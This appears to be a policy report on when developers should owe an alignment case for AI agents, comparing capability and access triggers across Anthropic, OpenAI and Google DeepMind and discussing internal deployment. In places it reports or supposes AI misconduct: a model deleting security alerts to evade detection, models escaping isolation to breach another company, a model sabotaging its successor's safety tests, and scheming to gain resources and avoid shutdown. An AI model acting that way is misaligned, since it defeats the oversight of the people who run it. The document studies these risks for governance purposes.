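A developer can look up what it has allowed an agent to do inside its own company, but once it sells an agent, customers make many of those decisions. OpenAI introduced Dots, which are always-on personal agents, on September 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, each Dot has its own cloud computer, and the user connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. More than 4,000 apps are available, according to the Japanese launch page, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026).

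Access tends to grow with use. *OpenAI's Dots* (Voorhees, 2026) describes an agent that started with access only to its own computer and asked for more as tasks required it. Voorhees found the requests natural and grew comfortable granting more, eventually including control of a Mac. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that by December, Dots could also sign in to websites through a password manager.

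Meta's agent, Muse, plans a task such as sending an email and carries it out once the user authorizes it. *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (Schenck, 2026) describes a separate agent, Sentinel, that helps stop Muse from doing things online that the user hasn't approved.

As the developer, OpenAI still sets the outer limits by deciding which apps a Dot can connect to and which actions always need approval. It also sets the defaults, which matter because many customers never change them. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, Dots became available by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces on November 18 unless an administrator opted out.

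A rule could therefore judge a product by the widest access any customer can give it. A developer could work that out before launch, and an outsider could check much of it. For example, the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry records, from public documents, what an earlier OpenAI agent could observe and act on. The drawback is that such a rule would treat a product the same whether three people or everybody had switched off approvals.

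A rule could instead use the access that customers have actually granted. OpenAI runs these agents on its own servers, so it should be able to count how many can spend money or act without asking. But the count is available only after launch, and it doesn't show what each connection lets an agent reach. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* acknowledges that the data an agent can reach in practice depends partly on permissions in the customer's own systems. The developer may also not know what kind of business the customer runs, such as a bakery or an electricity company.

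The first approach seems better for deciding whether a developer owes an alignment case, because it gives an answer before anyone is exposed to the risk. The second could show when the developer needs to revise the case. Both should take the number of users into account, because a fault that is a nuisance when an agent has access to one person's email could be a disaster in millions of accounts at once.

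### Open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights, which removes even the outer limits on access and permissions. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, connect it to any system, remove the approval steps and train it further. The developer can't see any of this and can't withdraw the model.

An access condition for a model with published weights could make sense only if it applied at the moment of publication. The developer would have to assume that somebody will give the model the widest access available to any user, so the condition would always be met, and whether the developer owed an alignment case would depend on capability alone. The case would also be harder to write, because it couldn't rely on monitoring or restricted permissions. The developer would have to show that the model couldn't or wouldn't do catastrophic harm, even after strangers had modified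 it.

Another answer is to put more of the duty on whoever runs the model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued for something close to this in October 2026. He wants companies to treat advanced models as insider risks, whether their weights are open or closed, according to *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026). His reason is that any capable actor with access to important systems, even one that isn't malicious, can make mistakes or be compromised by an attacker. Companies already handle powerful employees by verifying who they are, limiting their privileges and logging what they do.

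Nadella would keep these controls outside the model, so that the company supplying the model doesn't also control its use. The company using the model would decide what the model can access, keep tamper-proof records of what it does, and make sure an authorized person can stop it mid-task. No model would check its own work. The supplier's assurances wouldn't relieve the company using the model of responsibility, since nobody can yet trace a model's behavior to its training data or weights.

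Microsoft sells tools for managing AI agents, so it would benefit if companies took this advice. The advice is still sound, and it works for open weights because it doesn't depend on the developer, which no longer controls the model. However, it only helps if whoever runs the model is willing to follow it, and someone who downloads a model and wants no restrictions won't be. A company that uses a model can limit what the model does on the company's systems, but it usually knows too little about the model's training to argue that the model is aligned. Only the developer is well placed to make that argument, and for open weights it has to do so before publishing them.

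## Rules that combine capability with access

A rule that takes account of both what a model can do and what it has access to needs a way to combine the two. Let C stand for a model's capability and A for its access, both expressed as numbers, and let c, a and k be levels that somebody fixes in advance. A developer could owe an alignment case under any of four rules:

- **Capability only:** C ≥ c. The model is capable enough, whatever its access.
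- **Both:** C ≥ c and A ≥ a. This is a conjunctive trigger.
- **Either:** C ≥ c or A ≥ a. High capability or wide access is enough.
- **Graded:** C × A ≥ k. More access lowers the capability needed, and the reverse.

C has to mean something close to what Sharkey and colleagues call absolute capability. If a developer measured C using only the access a model already had, a model confined to a chat window would get a low C because of its low A, and the rule would count access twice.

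### What an access condition does to the duty

Suppose a developer must argue that a model is aligned whenever its capability C is at least c. Adding a requirement that its access A be at least a, without changing c, can exempt capable models with little access but can't cover any new models, because every model that meets both conditions already met the first. This holds for any thresholds and any measure of access. A rule that requires both conditions can cover models the old rule missed only if its capability threshold is lower than c.

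It may be reasonable to narrow the duty by requiring access as well as capability. Anthropic's old AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a full alignment case even for a model that only answered questions, which is hard to justify. But people who want access to count are often worried about somewhat weaker models with a great deal of access, and adding an access condition without lowering the capability threshold still leaves those models out.

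An invented example shows how far the four rules can differ. Capability (C) runs from 0 to 1. Access (A) is 0 for a model that only chats, 1 for an agent in a sandbox, 2 for a model that writes code under review, and 4 for a model that launches training runs alone. The levels are c = 0.6, a = 3 and k = 1.2. A company has a stronger model with C = 0.7 and a weaker one with C = 0.5. The table shows when the company would owe an alignment case, with the product C × A in the last column.

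| Model and access | Capability only | Both | Either | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, chat (0) | Yes | No | Yes | No (0) |
| Stronger, sandboxed agent (1) | Yes | No | Yes | No (0.7) |
| Stronger, code under review (2) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes (1.4) |
| Stronger, training runs alone (4) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (2.8) |
| Weaker, chat (0) | No | No | No | No (0) |
| Weaker, sandboxed agent (1) | No | No | No | No (0.5) |
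| Weaker, code under review (2) | No | No | No | No (1.0) |
| Weaker, training runs alone (4) | No | No | Yes | Yes (2.0) |

The capability-only rule never covers the weaker model, even when that model launches training runs by itself. Adding the access condition removes three of the four cases the company had to make and adds none. The graded rule exempts the stronger model while it chats or works in a sandbox, but covers it once it writes code. It also covers the weaker model once that model launches training runs.

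If the company lowers the conjunctive trigger's capability bar from 0.6 to 0.5, the trigger covers the weaker model at the highest level of access. It still exempts the stronger model at every lower level of access, including when that model writes the company's code. The conjunctive rule therefore needs a lower bar to cover cases that the capability-only rule missed, but it may still cover fewer cases overall.

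A company that wants to cover more cases without dropping any can keep the old threshold and add a second, lower one for models with more access, so that the rule applies when either C ≥ 0.6, or both C ≥ 0.5 and A ≥ 3. For the two models in the table, this gives the same results as the either-or rule. The rules differ for a very weak model, say with C = 0.1, that has permission to launch training runs. The either-or rule would require an argument about the model's aims, even though it may barely have any, while the two-threshold rule would require only ordinary testing.

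### The trouble with multiplying

The graded rule looks like the most sensible of the four because it reflects the idea that capability and access add to each other's danger, but it has the odd result of exempting some models however capable they are. Dividing k by A gives the capability a model needs to trigger the duty at each level of access, which is 0.3 for launching training runs, 0.6 for writing code under review, and 1.2 in a sandbox. Since capability stops at 1, no sandboxed model could trigger the duty. Neither could a model that only chats, because its product of capability and access is always zero. The rule would therefore exempt Sharkey and colleagues' persuasive system at a single terminal until somebody connected it to the internet.

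The access levels are also only a ranking. Launching training runs isn't twice as much access as writing code in any measurable sense, but the product depends on the ratio between their scores. If the company had scored code writing as 2.5 instead of 2, the weaker model would have reached 1.25 and triggered the duty at that access level too.

A company could avoid the false precision of a formula by setting a capability threshold for each kind of access, and another above which every model needs a case that it is aligned, whatever its access. The company would still have to choose the thresholds by judgment, but people could then debate whether a particular threshold was right for, say, editing training code.

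An access condition also changes when the duty begins. Under a capability-only rule, the duty begins when a developer has a new or improved model, which it can usually anticipate. With an access condition, an engineer could trigger the duty in an afternoon by giving an existing model more access. Writing an alignment case takes much longer, so the rule has to require the case before the developer grants the access.

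### Anthropic's threshold for high-stakes settings

A developer's threshold can mention access without making it a condition. For example, OpenAI's Astra model reached the company's Critical cybersecurity threshold in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains this threshold by what a model can do "with the right tools and access". The phrase describes how to measure capability, so a model can meet the threshold before anyone has given it those tools.

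Anthropic's threshold "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" makes access a condition. It is part of version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic still listed as the newest version on December 2, 2026. Anthropic calls the thresholds in that version "Capability or usage" thresholds, and this one combines four elements.

One condition is that the AI systems are "highly relied on", which could mean that the company would struggle to work without them or that people trust their output without checking much of it. The difference matters for a new model that gets write access to the training code on its first day. The model could already do damage, but on the first reading it might fall outside the threshold because the company doesn't yet depend on it. The second reading fits Anthropic's purpose better, because Anthropic worries that a model could manipulate the evidence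 people use to judge whether its successors are safe.

The systems must also have "extensive access to sensitive assets". Anthropic doesn't list the assets, but it expects the threshold to apply first to systems that major AI companies use heavily themselves, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and deployed. This suggests that the assets include training code, computing power and safety tests. Anthropic thinks the threshold may later apply to systems in government.

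The capability element is a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". It includes subterfuge because Anthropic is concerned with sabotage that can't be undone, which it says would generally be sabotage that nobody notices. People saw the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike failures at once and could start repairs, whereas a model that quietly gave its successor a hidden aim could do harm that nobody would know to repair.

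Finally, it must be plausible that these systems could use sabotage to permanently and substantially raise the chance of a global catastrophe. Anthropic adds the condition "if directed toward this goal", whether that direction is deliberate or accidental. The developer must therefore assume that the model has this goal and ask what it could do. If the threshold applied only to models that seemed inclined to sabotage, a developer could escape the duty by asserting that its model was well behaved, which is the claim an alignment case is supposed to support.

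Anthropic's trigger has several conditions, and Anthropic connects the plausibility of sabotage to the others with the words "such that". "Extensive" access and "moderate" ability therefore seem to mean as much of each as would make sabotage plausible. On that reading, more access can make up for less ability. A model with control of the training code might meet the trigger with only modest skill at hiding its work, while a model with narrower access would need more.

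Anthropic's earlier AI R&D-4 threshold covered any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Its nearest successor, the automated R&D threshold, is much harder to reach. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Anthropic recommends an argument about a model's aims at both of its current thresholds.

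Together, the two new thresholds resemble the two-bar rule, with a high bar for any model and a lower one for models with wide access. They may not cover a model that could replace one junior researcher but has little access, though it would have triggered the old duty. They may now cover a model that works throughout the company's codebase, even if it couldn't quite replace that researcher. This seems a good tradeoff for addressing the risk of sabotage.

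### Would numbers settle it?

Almost every important word in the high-stakes threshold requires judgment, including "highly", "extensive", "moderate" and "plausible". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, urges Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. Anthropic answers that it can't yet give much detail in advance about which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold.

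The automated R&D threshold includes a number, a doubling of the rate of progress, that has caused many problems. Anthropic defines doubling as making two years' worth of progress in one. In its example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, or ninefold overall, so a doubled rate would mean roughly 81-fold progress in a year. The developer has to compare the current rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

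Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July revision excludes cases in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady.

In August, Anthropic reported that the speedup was less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, thought it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed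 the threshold.

Having a number helped here because METR could show exactly how close the call was, but someone still had to judge what to measure and what to compare it with. Some aspects of access would be easier to count, since companies already record much of it, and a company could publish the figures at which it would regard access as "extensive". Deciding how much subterfuge is "moderate" will probably remain a matter of judgment for longer.

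### What Anthropic has promised

For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in another. The alignment case is in the recommendations column, where Anthropic writes that a developer whose systems meet the high-stakes threshold "should make a strong argument" that those systems will not carry out the sabotage the threshold describes. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally".

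In its risk reports, Anthropic plans to describe its systems' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring, and the overall level of risk. It also expects to meet the industry recommendation but won't guarantee it, partly because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

The reporting duties are firmer. Anthropic has promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report will discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed each threshold and, where relevant, whether it is meeting the recommended standard. If Anthropic decides between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of high-stakes misalignment than any it has already analyzed in public, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The regular reports must also cover certain unreleased models, including at least any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully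 autonomous research. This last requirement depends partly on how a model is used, and Anthropic has accepted it regardless of what its competitors do.

None of this obliges Anthropic to stop if its argument is weak. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If they want to go ahead despite high risk across the industry, mainly because they believe Anthropic's own models add little to it, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

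In February 2026, Anthropic explained that it made the change because fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. It also argues in the policy that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

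This is a serious argument against promising to pause unilaterally, but a much weaker one against promising to write an alignment case. Writing a case takes staff time and might reveal something useful to competitors, but a company wouldn't give up its lead unless a failed case required it to stop. Anthropic could have promised to write the case while leaving open what it would do if the case failed. In practice it has come close to this. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a long section on misalignment in high-stakes settings, organized around eight claims. The company is doing more than it has promised, which is better than the reverse, but it could do less next year without breaking its word.

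Anthropic makes some conditional promises to delay. If it has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and will delay development and deployment as needed. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can make such arguments and that its own protections fall short of theirs. Each promise applies only if all its conditions are met, and Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions about competitors may be hard to establish.

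Both promises also apply only to highly capable models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated R&D threshold. Wide access to sensitive assets, however dangerous, doesn't trigger either promise. Anthropic must also obtain an external review when a risk report covers highly capable models, defined the same way, and has significant redactions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time.

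It is not even clear whether Anthropic has such a model. Zinner reports that Anthropic announced in a November 10 filing to investors that it had met the automated R&D threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But a promise that applies to highly capable models is hard to interpret when the company has met the threshold and its newest released model hasn't.

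### Google DeepMind's "has been used"

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework bases its threshold for research acceleration on what has already happened. A model reaches the threshold when it "has been used" to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. Google DeepMind therefore doesn't need to estimate what the model could do in an ideal setup. It also doesn't need a separate access condition, since a model can't have sped up research without access to research work.

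This makes the evidence more concrete, because the company can look at what its researchers did with the model and how quickly they made progress, instead of relying on a forecast. It would still have to separate the model's contribution from the effects of more staff and more chips.

The drawback is that the threshold can't apply until the acceleration has happened. A very capable model that received access to the training code yesterday hasn't yet been used to speed up anything. If the danger is acceleration itself, a delay of a few months may be tolerable, though the developer could respond too late. If the danger is sabotage, the threshold applies too late, because the model could do the damage on its first day. A use-based trigger for an alignment case would have to refer to a planned use, such as "will have write access to training code", so that the developer makes the case before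 granting that access.

Anthropic words its own acceleration threshold as "observe or expect", which lets the company act on a forecast. In October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later, according to Zinner, it added that this had already happened. If the rule had covered only past use, Anthropic might have had no grounds for its November finding.

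But outsiders can check a record more easily than a forecast. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen because Anthropic had redacted them. A rule could require a case as soon as a developer plans the relevant use or discovers that it is already happening. Such a rule would still depend on facts, as Google DeepMind's wording does, but would remove most of the delay.

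### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

In February 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex showed that it can matter a lot whether a rule has one condition or two. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy. The watchdog group The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

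These were safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model with High cybersecurity capability. Since January, a California law had required large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so the group was also accusing OpenAI of breaking the law.

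OpenAI denied the allegation. In a note in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it had called its existing wording "ambiguous" and explained that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said of the wording, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." The Midas Project argued that even if the wording was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

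Both disputed conditions were capabilities rather than access, but the logic is the same. The Midas Project read the rule as C ≥ c, and OpenAI read it as C ≥ c plus a second condition. OpenAI's reading could only reduce the number of models covered, and it excluded GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project's reading covered.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for wanting both conditions. A model that is good at hacking might be able to get past a company's defenses, but to copy itself out or sabotage research it would probably also have to carry out a long plan without help. It is unclear whether the published framework included that second condition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary written when the framework came out in April 2025, described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards of this kind. This gives The Midas Project's position some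 support, but it doesn't prove that High cybersecurity capability was sufficient alone.

OpenAI also applied different standards of evidence to the two conditions. It had no definitive proof that the model's cybersecurity capability was High, but treated it as High because it couldn't rule that out. For autonomy, it relied on a lack of evidence that the model had the ability a serious attempt would require. Yet OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was using substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of work at a computer's command line. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* had listed long-range autonomy among its "Research Categories", for which OpenAI was still developing threat models and advanced tests. If OpenAI had applied the same caution to both conditions, it might have had to treat the model as meeting both.

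The system card also contained some evidence of autonomy. In simulated network attacks, the model completed 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with about 53 percent for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model kept making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. In one simulation, it found a key in a log, used it to get into the system that recorded security alerts, and deleted the alerts it had set off. The task was to evade detection, so this isn't evidence that the model would do this unprompted. None of these results shows that it could have carried out a long sabotage campaign inside OpenAI, but they make it harder to treat the second condition as clearly unmet.

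OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not be adequate for the formal report on safeguards against the risks of internal use. Under its own reading of the rule, OpenAI didn't yet need that report.

An access condition would have been easier to check in some respects. OpenAI could have looked up whether GPT-5.3-Codex could change the company's research code, but it had no good test of how long the model could pursue a plan. A phrase such as "extensive access" could still lead to the same kind of dispute if the company decides what it means after the model is ready. A rule that requires both capability and access needs to define each condition before then and specify what happens when the evidence on one of them is unclear. Treating an uncertain condition as met is the safer default, because otherwise a developer has less reason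 to build the missing test.

Wording a threshold better won't help if the company is willing to change it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will modify the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. If he is right, thresholds matter mainly as a record of what a company once thought dangerous, and outsiders can at least ask why it changed its mind.

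OpenAI has since proposed a simpler trigger for training. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026. The next month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls it an aspiration for this documentation to be as rigorous as a safety case. Because the training run itself would trigger the duty, nobody would have to decide whether a model was moderately capable or had extensive access. However, developers would have to write more arguments, some of them for models that pose little risk, and somebody would still have to define "frontier".

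## Use inside the developer's own company

OpenAI's proposal would apply while a model is in training, whereas older rules mostly applied when a developer released a model to the public. Internal deployment, when a company's own staff use a model for real work, comes between training and public release. Employees can connect the model to source code, internal messages and the machines that train other models, so it may have wider access at this stage than any customer will give it.

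A developer can use a model internally long before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. The company finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. If a developer waits until release to argue that a model is aligned, the model could be used inside the company for months without any such argument.

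### How internal use differs from release

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare internal and external use in three respects: configuration, access and applications.

Companies give a public system substantial safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, content filters and restrictions on what customers may use it for. Inside the company, the users are known employees and the company controls the environment, so it can accept more risk in return for a more useful system. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal systems can also be allowed to do things that no customer's system can, such as reading the company's private code, writing experimental code and launching training runs.

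Refusal training and content filters mainly stop people from misusing a model, so their absence matters less for alignment than for misuse. A model that obeys every request isn't necessarily pursuing aims of its own. But evidence from the public version doesn't show how a version without these safeguards (a "helpful-only" version) would behave with permission to launch training runs.

Kwon and Casper use "access" to mean what people can do to the system. A customer uses it through an interface that meters and logs each request. An employee may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, adjust its guidelines or change which tools it connects to. The employee could also make it cause harm, either deliberately or through a badly written prompt. AI systems can be users too. One system may decide which others to call, and the combination may behave in ways that none of them would alone.

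Internal applications also have higher stakes. A company might let an internal system analyze its customers' behavior in detail, plan its business strategy or design experiments for the next model. Users, researchers, journalists and competitors look for faults in a released system, but nobody outside the company can do that for an internal one. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must send regulators their trial plans before they start testing.

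Kwon and Casper rely mostly on companies' public statements, and they often describe the access internal systems can have without showing that a particular company has granted it. One part of their comparison is also out of date. By November 2026, OpenAI was applying the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons to staff use as to public use, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). What the model can reach still differs greatly between staff and public use.

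### A model that helps to build its successor

Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because what a company does with its best model today affects which models it can release later and how soon. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describing Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

Using a model to help test its successor can make the evidence in the successor's alignment case unreliable. Suppose a company asks its current model to write half the safety tests for the next one and summarize the results. If the current model has a hidden aim, it could leave out the tests that would expose the same aim in its successor. The successor passes, and the company cites the results in its alignment case. A reviewer might find nothing wrong with the case, because the fault is in how the company produced the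 evidence.

If a model has spent six months on the training data, code and tests for its successor, undoing its work is much harder than withdrawing a faulty product, because someone would have to find everything the model touched. An alignment case written at release would come too late to keep a misaligned model from doing this work.

The main scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors* extends the same concern over several generations. AI systems help human researchers build a better system, the company uses that system as a researcher, and the cycle repeats while people understand and oversee less of it. Stix and colleagues describe two ways this could go wrong. Progress could be so fast that neither governments nor the company could prepare for the results. A misaligned system could also gather computing power and other resources while pretending to be aligned, which researchers call scheming.

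There is reason to expect scheming even from a system without malice. Almost any long, complicated task goes better with more resources and no interruptions, so a system might seek resources and avoid shutdown merely because doing so helps with whatever it is trying to do. This idea, called the instrumental convergence hypothesis, remains unproven, although researchers have seen models scheme incompetently in controlled experiments.

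In their other scenario, a company, or a few people in it, uses a very capable model that nobody outside knows about to gain enough power to disrupt democratic institutions. An alignment case wouldn't prevent this, because a model that faithfully obeyed a few ambitious executives might still count as aligned. Preventing this requires limits on who can use the model and some way for outsiders to learn that it exists.

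Stix and colleagues make five recommendations with both scenarios in mind:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test a model for scheming before staff start to use it.
- They should decide who can use an advanced internal system and under what conditions, with different levels of access according to need.
- A dedicated team should monitor internal use, and an oversight board should supervise decisions about it.
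- Companies should share information about a system's abilities and safeguards with cleared staff and government agencies before internal use begins.
- Companies and governments should plan together for emergencies that get past the other measures.

They intend these layers to overlap, so that one may catch what another misses. Limiting the number of users, for example, reduces the chance of misuse but also leaves fewer people who know what the system can do. If only the company's leaders can use it, almost nobody can question how they do so.

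In April 2025, Stix and colleagues found no public evidence about what AI systems could access inside companies, and they described their account of how internal systems differ from public ones as speculative. Their claim about incentives was better supported. A company makes a public product safe partly to protect its reputation and please its customers, and both reasons are weaker when the only users are its own staff. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all adopted some kind of check before internal use.

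### OpenAI's stages

OpenAI's earliest checkpoint, proposed in September 2026, applies to training runs. OpenAI wants the safety documentation to cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. The investigations may prove the most useful part, because a developer that has to explain past incidents can't rely only on tests it chose itself. The guidelines are early, and OpenAI is still working to turn them into a framework. It concedes that rigor is harder to achieve for AI than for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

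OpenAI had already applied the idea to itself in August, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it trained and tested models on a smaller scale. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company wanted to assess the model's behavior, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead. It delayed the run because it did not yet have enough evidence, although nobody had shown that the run would be dangerous.

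OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced a broader set of checkpoints in November. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it doesn't believe alignment alone can yet prevent harm. The safety argument at this stage is mostly that the model couldn't do much harm, whatever its aims. OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. According to 日本時事新聞, it tightened these controls after models escaped their isolation in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. A central system can now stop a research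 model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The containment argument no longer works once staff use the model outside the isolated environment. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, and relies less on containment and more on alignment, filters and monitoring.

Before the move, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it doesn't. Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of work done with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to see what the model tends to do. After the move, OpenAI monitors everything the model does and watches especially for attempts to send confidential data out of the company. It also generally requires staff who use Codex to turn on an automatic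 reviewer, which sends risky actions back to the user.

The review before staff use comes close to having an access trigger. It is required when a model leaves the isolated environment, so nobody has to decide whether the model can replace a junior researcher. Because the rules are for frontier models, there is also a low capability condition. The trigger is therefore conjunctive, and it can cover models that a high capability threshold would miss.

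The tests provide some of the evidence needed for an alignment case. To complete the case, the developer would also have to explain why good behavior in replayed coding sessions is a reason to trust the model with live infrastructure, where it may encounter situations that no earlier model did.

OpenAI makes the decision internally. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's leaders, may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Under the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's top leadership could reject the panel's recommendations. That framework also has a separate capability trigger. If a model reaches a Critical threshold during development, OpenAI must have safeguards in place at that stage, even if it never plans to deploy the model.

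In its summer 2026 assessment, the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to take away its leadership's power to override the panel. It also urged the company to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use instead of afterward. The November rules call for this earlier evaluation, at least on paper.

OpenAI has also begun to let outsiders assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will assess the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Even restricted access could help, because outsiders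 otherwise have little chance of learning that a model failed the review for staff use. They are more likely to hear about a delayed release, as they did when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's waits and Google DeepMind's reviews

Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before it opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to wide use by its staff, according to the model's system card. The planned increase in internal use triggered the review, and Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems.

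A 24-hour review leaves enough time to run automated tests and read some of the results, but too little to observe a model on the long tasks that companies increasingly give it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that can act on their own for days or even weeks, so a single task could outlast the review. The review can therefore catch a model that misbehaves quickly and often, but it provides little evidence about slow or rare failures.

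In November 2026, Amodei announced a longer wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make AI more capable. A planned use of a new model triggers the wait, and the company doesn't have to measure the model's ability first. The wait addresses the loop that Stix and colleagues fear by delaying when a new model starts work on the next one.

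A waiting period sets a minimum time but no standard of evidence. If the model looks fine on the fourteenth day because nobody has examined it closely, the company has gained very little. The wait would work more like a duty to make an alignment case if Anthropic had to write down what it looked for during those two weeks, and if someone had the authority to extend them. Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days is not a substitute, because staff can keep using the model in the meantime.

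Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring an actual argument. It already reviewed a safety case before the external launch of a model that had reached a relevant capability threshold. In September 2025, it updated its Frontier Safety Framework to extend these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for machine learning research, so the trigger depends on both capability and scale of use. The company must show how it has reduced the risks to a manageable level, and its own governance body judges whether the case is adequate.

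This rule requires more than a test or a waiting period, but it may apply late. A model reaches the research acceleration threshold only once it has already sped up AI development, which it could hardly do without large-scale use inside the company. That use would therefore begin before the finding that is supposed to trigger a review of it. Google DeepMind would also have to define "large-scale", since "internal" might mean one laboratory or all of Google.

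### The cost to safety research

One objection to these checkpoints is that they slow down safety work too. Safety researchers need the newest models, because a method that works on last year's model may fail on this year's. They also want to use those models as assistants. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defense against other models. If a company keeps its best model in isolation for a month, it has to defend itself with a weaker one during that time.

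OpenAI reports that meeting its stricter security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, safety monitoring increases the computing power needed during development by about 20 percent. Researchers could have used some of that extra computing power for alignment experiments.

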